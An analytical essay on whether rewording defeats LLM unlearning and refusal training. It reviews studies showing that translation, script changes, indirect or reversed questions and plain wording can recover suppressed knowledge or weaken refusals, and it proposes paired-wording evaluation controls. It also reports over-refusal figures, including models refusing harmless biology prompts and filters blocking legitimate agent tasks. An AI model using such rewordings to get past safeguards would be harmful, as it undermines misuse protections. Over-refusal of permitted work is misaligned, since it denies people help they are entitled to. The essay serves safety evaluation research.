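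The paper gives only the most effective change for each of the 12 cases. This was putting five worked examples from another subject before the question in five cases, translation in another five, and removing jargon in one. In the last case, nothing beat the original wording. The count is a little biased against removing jargon, which made up only two of the 42 tests, compared with 17 sets of worked examples and 11 languages. If all the tests had been equally good, removing jargon would have come first in about 0.6 cases (12 × 2/42). It may also have helped in cases where another change helped more.

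The one case it won was Llama with RMU on computer security, where the simpler wording covered both the questions and the answer options. Accuracy rose from 0.060 to 0.164, nearly threefold. But accuracy on the questions that the model answered fell from 0.336 to 0.274. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of questions answered:

0.060 / 0.336 = 0.18 with the original wording, and 0.164 / 0.274 = 0.60 with plain wording.

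The whole gain came from willingness, not from recognition or competence. Willingness here has the broad sense of giving a usable answer, because unlearned models often produce nonsense instead of refusing. Accuracy on the answered questions was close to the 0.25 expected from blind guessing and well below the 0.466 the model scored before unlearning.

The result looks even weaker after correcting for blind guesses, as with the slang selection task. The share of answered questions that the model knew is then (0.336 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.115 for the original wording and 0.032 for plain wording. Multiplying each by the share of questions answered gives about 2% of the whole test in both cases. The model answered over three times as many questions in plain wording, but the extra right answers look like luck. Doshi and Stickland report a statistical test confirming that the models' answers were not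 random, but an accuracy of 0.274 implies very little knowledge.

The table shows the same correction applied to three other cases. The last two columns give the estimated share of all questions that the model answered from knowledge.

| Case | Most effective change | Questions answered | Answered from knowledge | Before unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RMU, computer security | Jargon removed | 18% → 60% | 2% → 2% | 29% |
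| Zephyr, RMU, general biology | Telugu | 25% → 96% | 5% → 8% | 53% |
| Llama, LLMU, WMDP biology | Hindi | 5% → 77% | 2% → 24% | 61% |
| Llama, LLMU, general biology | Worked examples in chemistry | 20% → 62% | 9% → 32% | 59% |

Rewording brought back a good deal of knowledge in the two LLMU cases and hardly any in the two RMU cases. Llama still had the knowledge after RMU, even though plain words didn't bring it out. After some further training on ordinary web text, it scored 0.468 on the computer security test, the same as before unlearning.

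The paper's most striking figure, a 1,750% rise in accuracy after translation into Farsi, is also easy to misread. Accuracy rose from 0.010 to 0.178, which is still below what a model would score by guessing at every question.

### Technical terms as triggers

Other evidence also suggests that particular words matter in unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that RMU needs very little text. Training on the full forget set for WMDP biology lowered Zephyr's accuracy from 64.7% to 30.5%, and training for longer on a random 5% of the set lowered it to 28.0%. The researchers then had another model pick out the words in these small samples that were most relevant to the subject. Training on those words alone produced most of the effect.

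A short list of terms is therefore enough to make a model fail. Avoiding those terms doesn't necessarily produce a correct answer, and in the computer security case above, plain wording mostly produced guesses.

Terms from the forget set can also make models less accurate on unrelated questions. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong option in each of a set of general-knowledge questions with the scientific name of the virus that causes COVID-19, a frequent term in the forget set. Accuracy fell by an average of 23.3% for RMU and two similar methods, and by 43.3% for six methods related to NPO, even though an absurd wrong option should, if anything, make a question easier.

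A paired test on an unlearned model could therefore favour informal wording even on harmless subjects, because the technical version would contain more of the words that disrupt the model. The gap would reflect the unlearning rather than what the model had learned under each name. Over-refusal can favour informal wording in a similar way.

Ordinary words can cause the same trouble. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, trained models to forget the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart after launch. They then asked the models which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L, but models trained with any of five existing unlearning methods gave a wrong answer or gibberish.

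### Other formats, clues and missing names

Question format has a large effect on how much a model appears to have forgotten. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) trained two models to forget facts about 200 famous people and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. The table shows the relative drop for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice |
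|---|---|---|---|
| Training on refusals | 58% | 34% | 6% |
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% |

The refusal method trained models on direct questions and worked best on them. Gradient ascent and NPO trained models on ordinary text, which made the words of the answer less probable, but a multiple-choice question only requires the model to give a letter. The columns aren't fully comparable, because blind guessing keeps the probability of the right letter at about 25%. Even complete forgetting would have lowered it from 71% to 25%, a relative drop of 65%, but a 6% drop is still very small compared with that.

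Peleg and colleagues varied the content of the question more. They asked about each of 25 facts on the Challenger disaster directly, indirectly and in reverse. An indirect question leaves out the name, for example by asking how many seconds into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred. A reversed question supplies the fact and asks for the name, as in "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" Each question had 15 versions, and a fact counted as known if any version revealed it.

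After RMU training on an older, narrower dataset, a small Llama model still answered correctly on 4% of the facts when asked directly, 80% when indirect questions were included, and 100% when the questions were reversed. After NPO training, the figures were 16%, 28% and 92%. The reversed questions probably exaggerate how much knowledge survived. For example, a model asked which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch could name Challenger without remembering the time, because only two shuttles were ever lost. Indirect questions are better evidence because the model has to supply the forgotten fact itself.

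Maharjan and Liu (2026) left names out of the questions in *ShadowBench*. They gave a model one fact about a person and asked it to choose another fact about the same person. They kept only questions that Qwen3-8B could answer before it was trained to forget Elon Musk. After the training, it still answered 58% to 69% of them correctly, depending on the method. It wrote Musk's name in its reasoning in about nine cases out of ten.

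That is good evidence that some knowledge survived, but the drop from 100% is a poor measure of how much the model forgot about Musk. Its score on similar questions about people it was supposed to remember also fell from 100%, to between 74% and 77%, so much of the apparent forgetting was general damage to the model.

Leaving out a name makes questions harder for ordinary models too. When a description replaced the names of lesser-known actors, accuracy fell by 21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Indirect wording can therefore get around suppression but also make the subject harder to recognize. Obscure slang could do the same, in which case a low score on slang questions would not prove that unlearning had worked.

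### 174 languages and scripts

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of rewording. Its September 2026 benchmark covers 174 combinations of language and script and 25 types of English paraphrase, one of which leaves the question unchanged as a control. It also has the baseline that most of the earlier tests lack.

The researchers first taught small models a set of facts, mostly invented ones about fictional authors. They trained a second copy of each model without the facts to be forgotten, which shows how well a model does if it never learned them. They then applied unlearning to the first copy and measured the average probability *p* that each model gave to the right answers. Residual access is

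*R* = (*p* after unlearning − *p* never taught) / (*p* before unlearning − *p* never taught).

If the three probabilities were 0.90 before unlearning, 0.30 after unlearning and 0.10 for the model that was never taught the facts, *R* would be (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.25, so the model would have kept a quarter of what it gained from learning them. A value of 0 means the model does no better than one that never saw the facts. The effects of guessing and of clues in the question mostly cancel out because they help the comparison model too.

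For the main comparison, the researchers trained models to learn and then forget the facts in one language at a time, using three model families and 27 languages. They stopped each run once it had removed at least 95% of the gain in that language, so that no method could look better by training for longer. The table shows the percentage of the gain that each method removed (1 − *R*).

| Method | Same language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Access left in the worst language |
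|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 75.4% |

SimNPO is a simpler form of NPO, and GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set. RMU appears to work perfectly in the training language, but it removed at least 90% of the gain in only 18% of the other languages. GradDiff reached that level in 71% of them, but it overshot. Its figure of 110.5% means that the right answers became less likely than in a model that had never seen them.

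The third column of the table is the closest to slang, because someone who asks about a "nifty fifty" changes only the question and still expects an answer in English. Changing only the question's language left 4% to 9% of the gain on average, which is fairly reassuring.

Hindi speakers often write their language in Latin letters, which changes the spelling but not the words or grammar. Skow and colleagues trained models to forget facts using questions in one script, then tested them with questions in both, always with answers in the native script. In one example, they used romanized questions to make a model forget which genre a fictional author writes in. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 for the romanized question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in the native script.

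Over 16 runs, the answer's log-probability dropped further when the test used the same script as the training, by an extra 6.05 for SimNPO and 8.26 for RMU (factors of about 420 and 3,900 in probability). This is hard to reconcile with the modest effect of changing the question's language in the main comparison. The Hindi runs lasted for a fixed number of steps instead of stopping at a set level of forgetting, which may explain some of the difference. The Hindi result also probably overstates the effect slang could have, because a new script replaces nearly every token in the question, while a slang term replaces only a few.

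### Synonyms and grammar

The English paraphrases are closer to ordinary rewording, but most of them change the grammar. None is slang, and the synonym swaps come closest to a change of register. The researchers compared the types in pairs on the same questions, and a type won when its wording led the model to assign the right answer a higher probability. A type that made no difference would win about half the time.

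| Type of paraphrase | Wins before unlearning | Wins after SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Different modal verb construction | 77.7% | 67.6% |
| Rearranged clauses | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| Question turned into a request, or the reverse | 53.7% | 58.1% |
| Synonym | 52.1% | 47.4% |
| Expression with the same meaning in context | 53.0% | 45.7% |

Skow and colleagues emphasize that modal verb changes leave the most access after unlearning. But these changes had a larger lead before unlearning, so they seem to be easy wordings in general rather than a special way around the training. Rearranged clauses and changed sentence types each gained four points in win rate, while the two kinds of synonym lost five and seven. If suppression depended mainly on individual words, synonyms should have gained. But win rates only rank the paraphrases, so all of them could have left a lot of access or very little.

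The invented facts are a further limitation because the models learned them only from a small set of questions and texts. A real fact about a popular lens appears in thousands of places under several names for the lens, and some of what photographers know may appear only under its nickname. Unlearning from textbook prose might leave that material untouched, and a benchmark built on fictional authors couldn't detect this. The researchers also used 100 real news documents, but only to test a method for choosing which languages to train on.

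These experiments are strong evidence that current unlearning often suppresses knowledge when a question is asked in some forms but leaves it available in others, especially other languages, scripts and formats. They are much weaker evidence about register. Slang could well get past unlearning that used only technical text, but the one result from plain wording consists almost entirely of guesses, and synonyms had no advantage. Even if slang did raise an unlearned model's score, that would show that the suppression was less effective on slang, not that the model had learned more from informal sources.

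### Forgetting in more than one wording

If suppression depends on the wording used in training, training on more wordings should extend it. Peleg and colleagues tested this with a broader dataset that included reversed questions and many paraphrases. The share of Challenger facts that survived NPO in reversed questions fell from 92% to zero, partly because the new data included questions of that type. But the share that survived in direct or indirect questions also fell, from 28% to 12%, although the new data contained no indirect questions. RMU improved less, with the share falling from 80% to 68% on direct and indirect questions and from 100% to 96% on reversed ones.

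Wider training also makes models produce more gibberish. Skow and colleagues taught nine models the same facts in six languages, then trained them to forget those facts in one, three or all six. After training in English alone, 55% of answers about the forgotten facts still disclosed them fully, and 3% were gibberish. With all six languages, full disclosure fell to 14%, but gibberish rose to 17%. The best choice of three languages came close, with 20% full disclosure and 13% gibberish.

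Adding slang to a forget set would probably take fewer resources, since slang shares most of its grammar and vocabulary with standard English. But many slang terms are ordinary words with a second meaning. A model trained to forget everything about a "nifty fifty" might make mistakes with the number fifty, as other models did with the letters in "Challenger".

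## How dangerous-knowledge tests and refusal data are worded

A test written entirely in technical terms could miss what a model knows under informal names. Similarly, a model trained to refuse mostly technical requests might not refuse informal ones. The best-known tests of dangerous knowledge mostly use technical terms. Refusal datasets are more mixed, and many of the public ones use plain requests, but developers rarely publish the examples they use to train their own models.

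### Knowledge tests written by experts

WMDP, which many unlearning experiments use, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain that they wanted a public measure of hazardous knowledge and a target for unlearning methods. Academics and technical consultants first worked out how a model might help an attacker, then wrote questions about the knowledge involved. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. To avoid publishing sensitive information, the team asked about related or preliminary knowledge and removed anything that US export controls cover.

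Specialists write the short exam questions, so the wording is mostly technical. Some of the computer security questions also involve program code or network data, which have no slang version.

Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, while a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous. But a model that had learned a fact only under an informal name could get the technical question wrong, and its low score would be falsely reassuring. Such cases are probably uncommon in WMDP, because much of its biology comes from published research, which uses technical names.

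The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical laboratory knowledge. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts developed and reviewed its questions about lab methods and troubleshooting, and the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. Of its 279 questions, 172 need an image and 107 are text only. Experts scored 21.1% on the text questions. Weidener and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in their own specialties. The troubleshooting questions are probably worded more like messages between specialist colleagues than like a textbook.

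*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down. Finding an answer may require tracking down a paper's author or knowing people in the field. This knowledge is the scientists' counterpart of what amateur photographers tell each other about a "nifty fifty".

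Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, criticize existing tests for ignoring differences in attackers' abilities. They also object to tests that replace notorious bacteria with safer stand-ins, because the public text about the two differs and a model may have learned different things about each. A model could also learn different things about the amateur and scientific names for one thing, if amateurs and scientists write about different aspects of it.

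### Plain requests in refusal datasets

General refusal datasets cover many kinds of harm, such as harassment and fraud, and most such requests don't need technical terms. SORRY-Bench starts from ordinary requests, then adds slang and technical versions. NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 contains 34,248 samples of interactions between people and language models, which probably include a lot of casual writing.

Datasets for measuring over-refusal also rely on everyday words. Weidener and colleagues describe XSTest as 250 handwritten harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A model could similarly mistake a photographer's question about how to shoot a bride against the light for a harmful request, even though it contains no technical terms. OR-Bench applies the same idea to 80,000 prompts. It tested 32 models and found that those with stronger safety training also refused more harmless requests.

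If developers' training data resembles these datasets, models have been trained on more plain requests than technical ones. That would fit the 2024 SORRY-Bench results, in which technical terms weakened refusals more than slang did. But a public benchmark is weak evidence of what a developer used in training. Weidener and colleagues cite research showing that the mix of refusals in training data strongly predicts how a model behaves once released. That research sorted refusals by their reason, such as inability or policy, not by register.

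Refusal tests in biology use more technical wording. RefusalBench words its requests for help with protein design as a working scientist would. BioTIER is a partial exception because its writers deliberately varied the wording.

### BioTIER

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio, published *BioTIER* in July 2026. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt passed three rounds of review. Models should refuse 398 of them when the request comes from an ordinary user. Of these, 249 cover the most dangerous subjects, and 149 cover research with both beneficial and harmful uses, which the researchers would let models answer for verified scientists. The other 144 prompts are harmless, though 60 of them were written to come close to a dangerous subject.

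The prompts range in tone from academic to casual and urgent, in length from one sentence to several paragraphs, and in apparent skill from novice to expert. Some name no organism. The aim was to stop a model from doing well just by reacting to alarming words.

The researchers sent each prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers. They counted a prompt as refused if the developer's systems reported blocking it. Otherwise, three language models voted on whether the response contained the substance of what the user had asked for. They did not judge whether the answer was correct, so BioTIER measures models' willingness to answer and gives little evidence of their competence.

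The share of risky prompts that models refused ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. The table also gives the share of harmless prompts refused and Youden's *J*, the difference between the two shares. The ranges come from published figures for groups of models.

| Model | Risky prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 23.7% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 21.3% | 0.74 |
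| Grok 4.20, May run | 80.2% | 2.2% to 4.7% | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 0% to 2% | 0.04 to 0.06 |

Most of the 52 models refused less than 2% of the harmless prompts. Marshall and colleagues say that the strictest models over-refuse near dangerous subjects, not across biology as a whole. Their claim is mostly right. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 23 of the 60 harmless prompts near a dangerous subject (38%), but also 10 of the other 84 (12%), on topics such as protein engineering and stem cells.

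Refusal rates also changed over time. When the researchers repeated the test on four models in July, the refusal rate on risky prompts had risen by 28 percentage points since May for Gemini 3.1 Pro, fallen by 15 for GPT-5.5 and by 12 for Grok 4.20, and stayed the same for Claude Opus 4.8. All three changes are larger than the nine-point rise that slang produced for GPT-5.5 on SORRY-Bench, so anyone who tested technical wording in May and slang in July could easily mistake a model update for an effect of wording.

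### What the skill score measures

Marshall and colleagues compared models using principal component analysis, which summarizes many measurements with a few scales. The main scale accounts for 61% of the variation and reflects how often a model refuses. The second accounts for 10% and reflects which prompts it refuses. A prompt's position on the second scale correlated with how practical or conceptual the prompt was (*r* = 0.36). Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

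The correlation with skill was −0.061 (*p* = 0.156). With 542 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.02, so any relationship is weak. This suggests that the main qualitative difference between models has little to do with whether a prompt sounds as if a novice or an expert wrote it.

Sounding like a novice could still affect refusals. If every model refused novices' prompts ten points less often than experts' prompts, the scale would not register the effect, because the models would not differ. Gemini models scored each prompt's apparent skill, which is not the same as its vocabulary, since a novice can copy a technical term and an expert can write casually. The published correlations cover skill, detail, creativity, practicality and length, but not tone.

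### Why unpaired prompts cannot isolate wording

BioTIER's casual prompts ask for different things than its academic prompts do, so a difference in refusals between the two sets could come from the subject as easily as from the wording.

Suppose a photography test has 100 casual questions, of which 80 are easy, and 100 technical questions, of which 20 are easy. A model gets 80% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones right in either register. It will score

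The result is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.74 on the casual questions and 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.56 on the technical ones.

The 18-point gap comes entirely from the choice of questions, so adding more questions of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but leave it just as misleading.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), which gives biology tasks to AI agents, has a similar problem. It compares 61 legitimate research tasks, many containing words that might trigger a safety filter, with 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones.

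The two rates were closely correlated across the combinations (*r* = 0.91), and Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that refusals follow surface wording. But a strict system that refused more of everything would produce the same correlation. Wording is still a plausible explanation, because most refusals came from filters that acted before the model had analysed the task. To establish it, the researchers would have to write each task with and without the alarming words.

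RefusalBench shows how to match prompts. It puts them in groups of three that keep the task the same and change the protein. The researchers also checked that prompt lengths did not differ significantly between risk levels and that no technical keyword appeared at only one level. A test of register would instead keep the task and the risk the same and change only the words.

### What developers' system cards report

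Developers define some risk thresholds in terms of people with little training. The system card for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* sets the "High" threshold in biology at meaningfully helping a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a threshold for helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Yet one of Anthropic's tests for this threshold is the VCT, which experts wrote.

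Anthropic also had experts and non-experts question Mythos 5.1 in their own words. Its STEM fellows, staff with scientific training, reported that they needed their subject knowledge to frame questions that produced useful answers. This is some evidence that expert phrasing gets more useful answers, but framing a question includes knowing what to ask, and the fellows did not ask the same question in two wordings. According to the card, users who knew how to challenge the model also caught more of its errors, an advantage of expertise unrelated to vocabulary.

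Anthropic tests harmful requests across 16 policy areas in seven languages, including Arabic and Hindi, and reports the average. Without extra instructions, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. An average over languages can't show whether the model responds differently to slang and formal requests in the same language.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests that use conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use, which should include the informal ways people write. OpenAI selected cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary conversations. The tests also measure refusals of legitimate requests. But OpenAI reports the scores by category of harm, so they wouldn't show whether register has an effect.

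### Models without refusal training

Anthropic ran some of its biology tests on an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 because refusals had lowered the scores. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an earlier case, in which OpenAI gave novices and experts a research version of the model that didn't refuse biologically risky questions.

Testing a helpful-only model removes most of the problem of unwillingness to answer. Anthropic's helpful-only model still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, though the company thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

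A model that does not refuse can still fail to recognize a term. In the pilot by Ackerman and colleagues, a model sometimes mistook the name of a bacterium for "Brussels sprouts" and wrote about the vegetable. The researchers had altered some of the prompts, which may have caused the confusion, and they excluded these answers from the evaluation. No change to refusal training would have made the answers correct. Likewise, a helpful-only model that has never seen the phrase "nifty fifty" will try to answer a question about one and may get the subject wrong.

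### Three uses of a score

To estimate capability, a developer needs to know the most a model can do. In OpenAI's 2025 paper, the released models scored about 0% on a set of long biological questions because they always refused, while experts scored about 20%. The models' score reflects their safeguards and shows almost nothing about what they know. A helpful-only model should be asked each question in several wordings, and a fact could count as known if any wording produces it.

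Counting the best result has a cost, because each new wording is another chance to guess. On a question with four options, blind guessing succeeds 25% of the time with one attempt. With two independent attempts, at least one succeeds

1 − 0.75² = 0.44, or 44% of the time.

The technical wording therefore needs two attempts as well before anyone credits the second wording with revealing more knowledge.

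To check safeguards, testers need to use the same product as the public, including its filters, and the wording people would use. The weakest register matters more than the average, since a strong refusal in technical prose doesn't protect against the same request in plain words. Testers also need harmless requests in each register, or a system that refused all slang would look ideal. The results apply to the whole system, which may include more than one model. Anthropic has said, for example, that Fable 5 passes many sensitive biology requests to Opus 5.

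Comparing models requires using the same wording for each. Suppose model A answers 80% of photography questions correctly in technical terms and 60% in hobbyist terms, while model B gets 74% and 72%. Model A leads by 6 points on the technical version and trails by 12 on the hobbyist version. Averaging the two would put B ahead by 3 points without showing why, so both scores are worth publishing.

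Common standards don't yet require results by register. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends shared benchmarks with results for each type of biological risk and for false alarms on harmless prompts. A breakdown by register would be a natural addition. NTI, a security nonprofit, and the research organization Concordia AI have launched an international working group on biological evaluations. The group could agree on how to report these results.

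### What follows for refusal training

If a developer finds that its model refuses harmful requests less reliably when they are worded in slang, it can add slang requests to its training data. Some of these have to be harmless, or the model may learn to treat slang itself as a warning sign and refuse to explain why a "nifty fifty" (a 50mm camera lens) focuses badly.

Developers can't train a model on every possible wording, so they also need to know whether it refuses requests in wordings it has not seen. OpenAI checks this for jailbreaks by taking half the prompts in each of its fixed tests from an attacking program that supplied no training data, and GPT-6 Astra still refused at high rates. A developer could similarly leave one register out of training and use it only for testing.

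Filters outside the model need the same test, because retraining the model won't change what a separate filter blocks. In the agent benchmark, GPT-5.5's provider filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. A developer who treated all of these as the model's refusals would try to fix the model, when the filter had caused most of them.

### Whether knowledge tests need informal wording

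The best reason to add informal wording is that the people in the developers' threat models may not write like experts. Questions in expert wording can measure a model's knowledge, but not how much of it a novice could get. Informal questions might also test for material that amateurs share only among themselves. They would take little work to add, since the answer key already exists.

The argument for using only expert wording is convincing for most facts in WMDP, which come from technical sources, but weaker for practical tips. It holds that a safety test should measure the most a model can do, and that expert questions probably come close to that maximum because technical terms are less ambiguous and Anthropic's fellows needed their expertise to get useful answers. For practical tips, nobody can tell whether technical wording elicits all of them without also trying slang or hobbyist terms.

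Another objection is that wording may have too little effect to matter. After Anthropic recently updated its version of the VCT, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 while Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Changes this large would hide an effect of one or two points. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* also reports that the public benchmarks have all saturated rapidly. If a model already scores near the top, new wording can't raise its score much, and the developer probably has safeguards in place. These are good reasons not to rewrite whole tests, but a paired sample could still detect a larger effect on less saturated tests or smaller models.

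Publishing the informal versions could also help people misuse a model by giving them a list of wordings that weaken refusals. Testers can avoid this by restricting access to the prompts and publishing only overall rates. BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal already restrict access to their full sets.

On balance, knowledge tests should keep their expert wording and add a small sample of the same questions reworded in other registers. The case for informal wording is much stronger in tests of safeguards, which are meant to show how the product responds to the people who use it.

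### Controls for a fair comparison

The two versions of a question have to mean the same thing, which can be hard to achieve. Photographers usually use "nifty fifty" to mean an inexpensive 50 mm lens with a maximum aperture of about f/1.8. "50 mm fixed-focal-length lens" also covers professional lenses that cost many times more, so a question about poor focus could have a different best answer. "Inexpensive 50 mm f/1.8 fixed-focal-length lens" is a closer match. A second photographer could check a pair by translating the technical version back into hobbyist terms without seeing the original. If the result is a question about a different fact, the pair needs revision.

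Testers should check whether the model recognizes a term by asking what it means in its sentence. They should ask in a separate conversation, because asking in the same one could help the model with the main question. They should report recognition failures and keep those questions in the overall score, because real users would run into the same failures. A second score, limited to pairs in which the model recognized both names, would give a better estimate of competence.

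Each response also needs a code for what happened, with separate codes for a filter's block, the model's own refusal, a misunderstanding, an empty reply and an answer from a fallback model. Partial answers need a code too, because Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 models sometimes hedged but still helped with the riskiest prompts.

Graders should not know which wording produced an answer. An answer that repeats "nifty fifty" reveals the wording, so someone should replace every name for the lens with "the lens" before grading. The choice of grader also matters. RefusalBench never used a company's model to judge another model from the same company, whereas BioTIER's judges, which came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also graded those companies' models.

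Finally, testers should send both wordings on the same day, in random order, and compare the answers pair by pair. The table shows an invented result for 200 pairs of photography questions.

| | Right in hobbyist terms | Wrong in hobbyist terms |
|---|---|---|
| Right in technical terms | 120 | 30 |
| Wrong in technical terms | 18 | 32 |

The model scores 75% on questions worded in technical terms and 69% on the same questions in hobbyist terms. The difference comes from the 48 pairs where it got only one version right, the technical one in 30 and the hobbyist one in 18. If wording had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 11% of the time, so the test would need more questions to establish that the model does better with technical terms.

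The 18 questions that the model got right only in hobbyist terms could reveal knowledge that a technical test misses, or they could be luck. The testers could check by asking the technical versions a second time. If about 18 of the 50 wrong answers become right on the repeat, the hobbyist wording has revealed nothing extra. If only three do, most of the 18 probably reflect knowledge that the technical wording failed to bring out.
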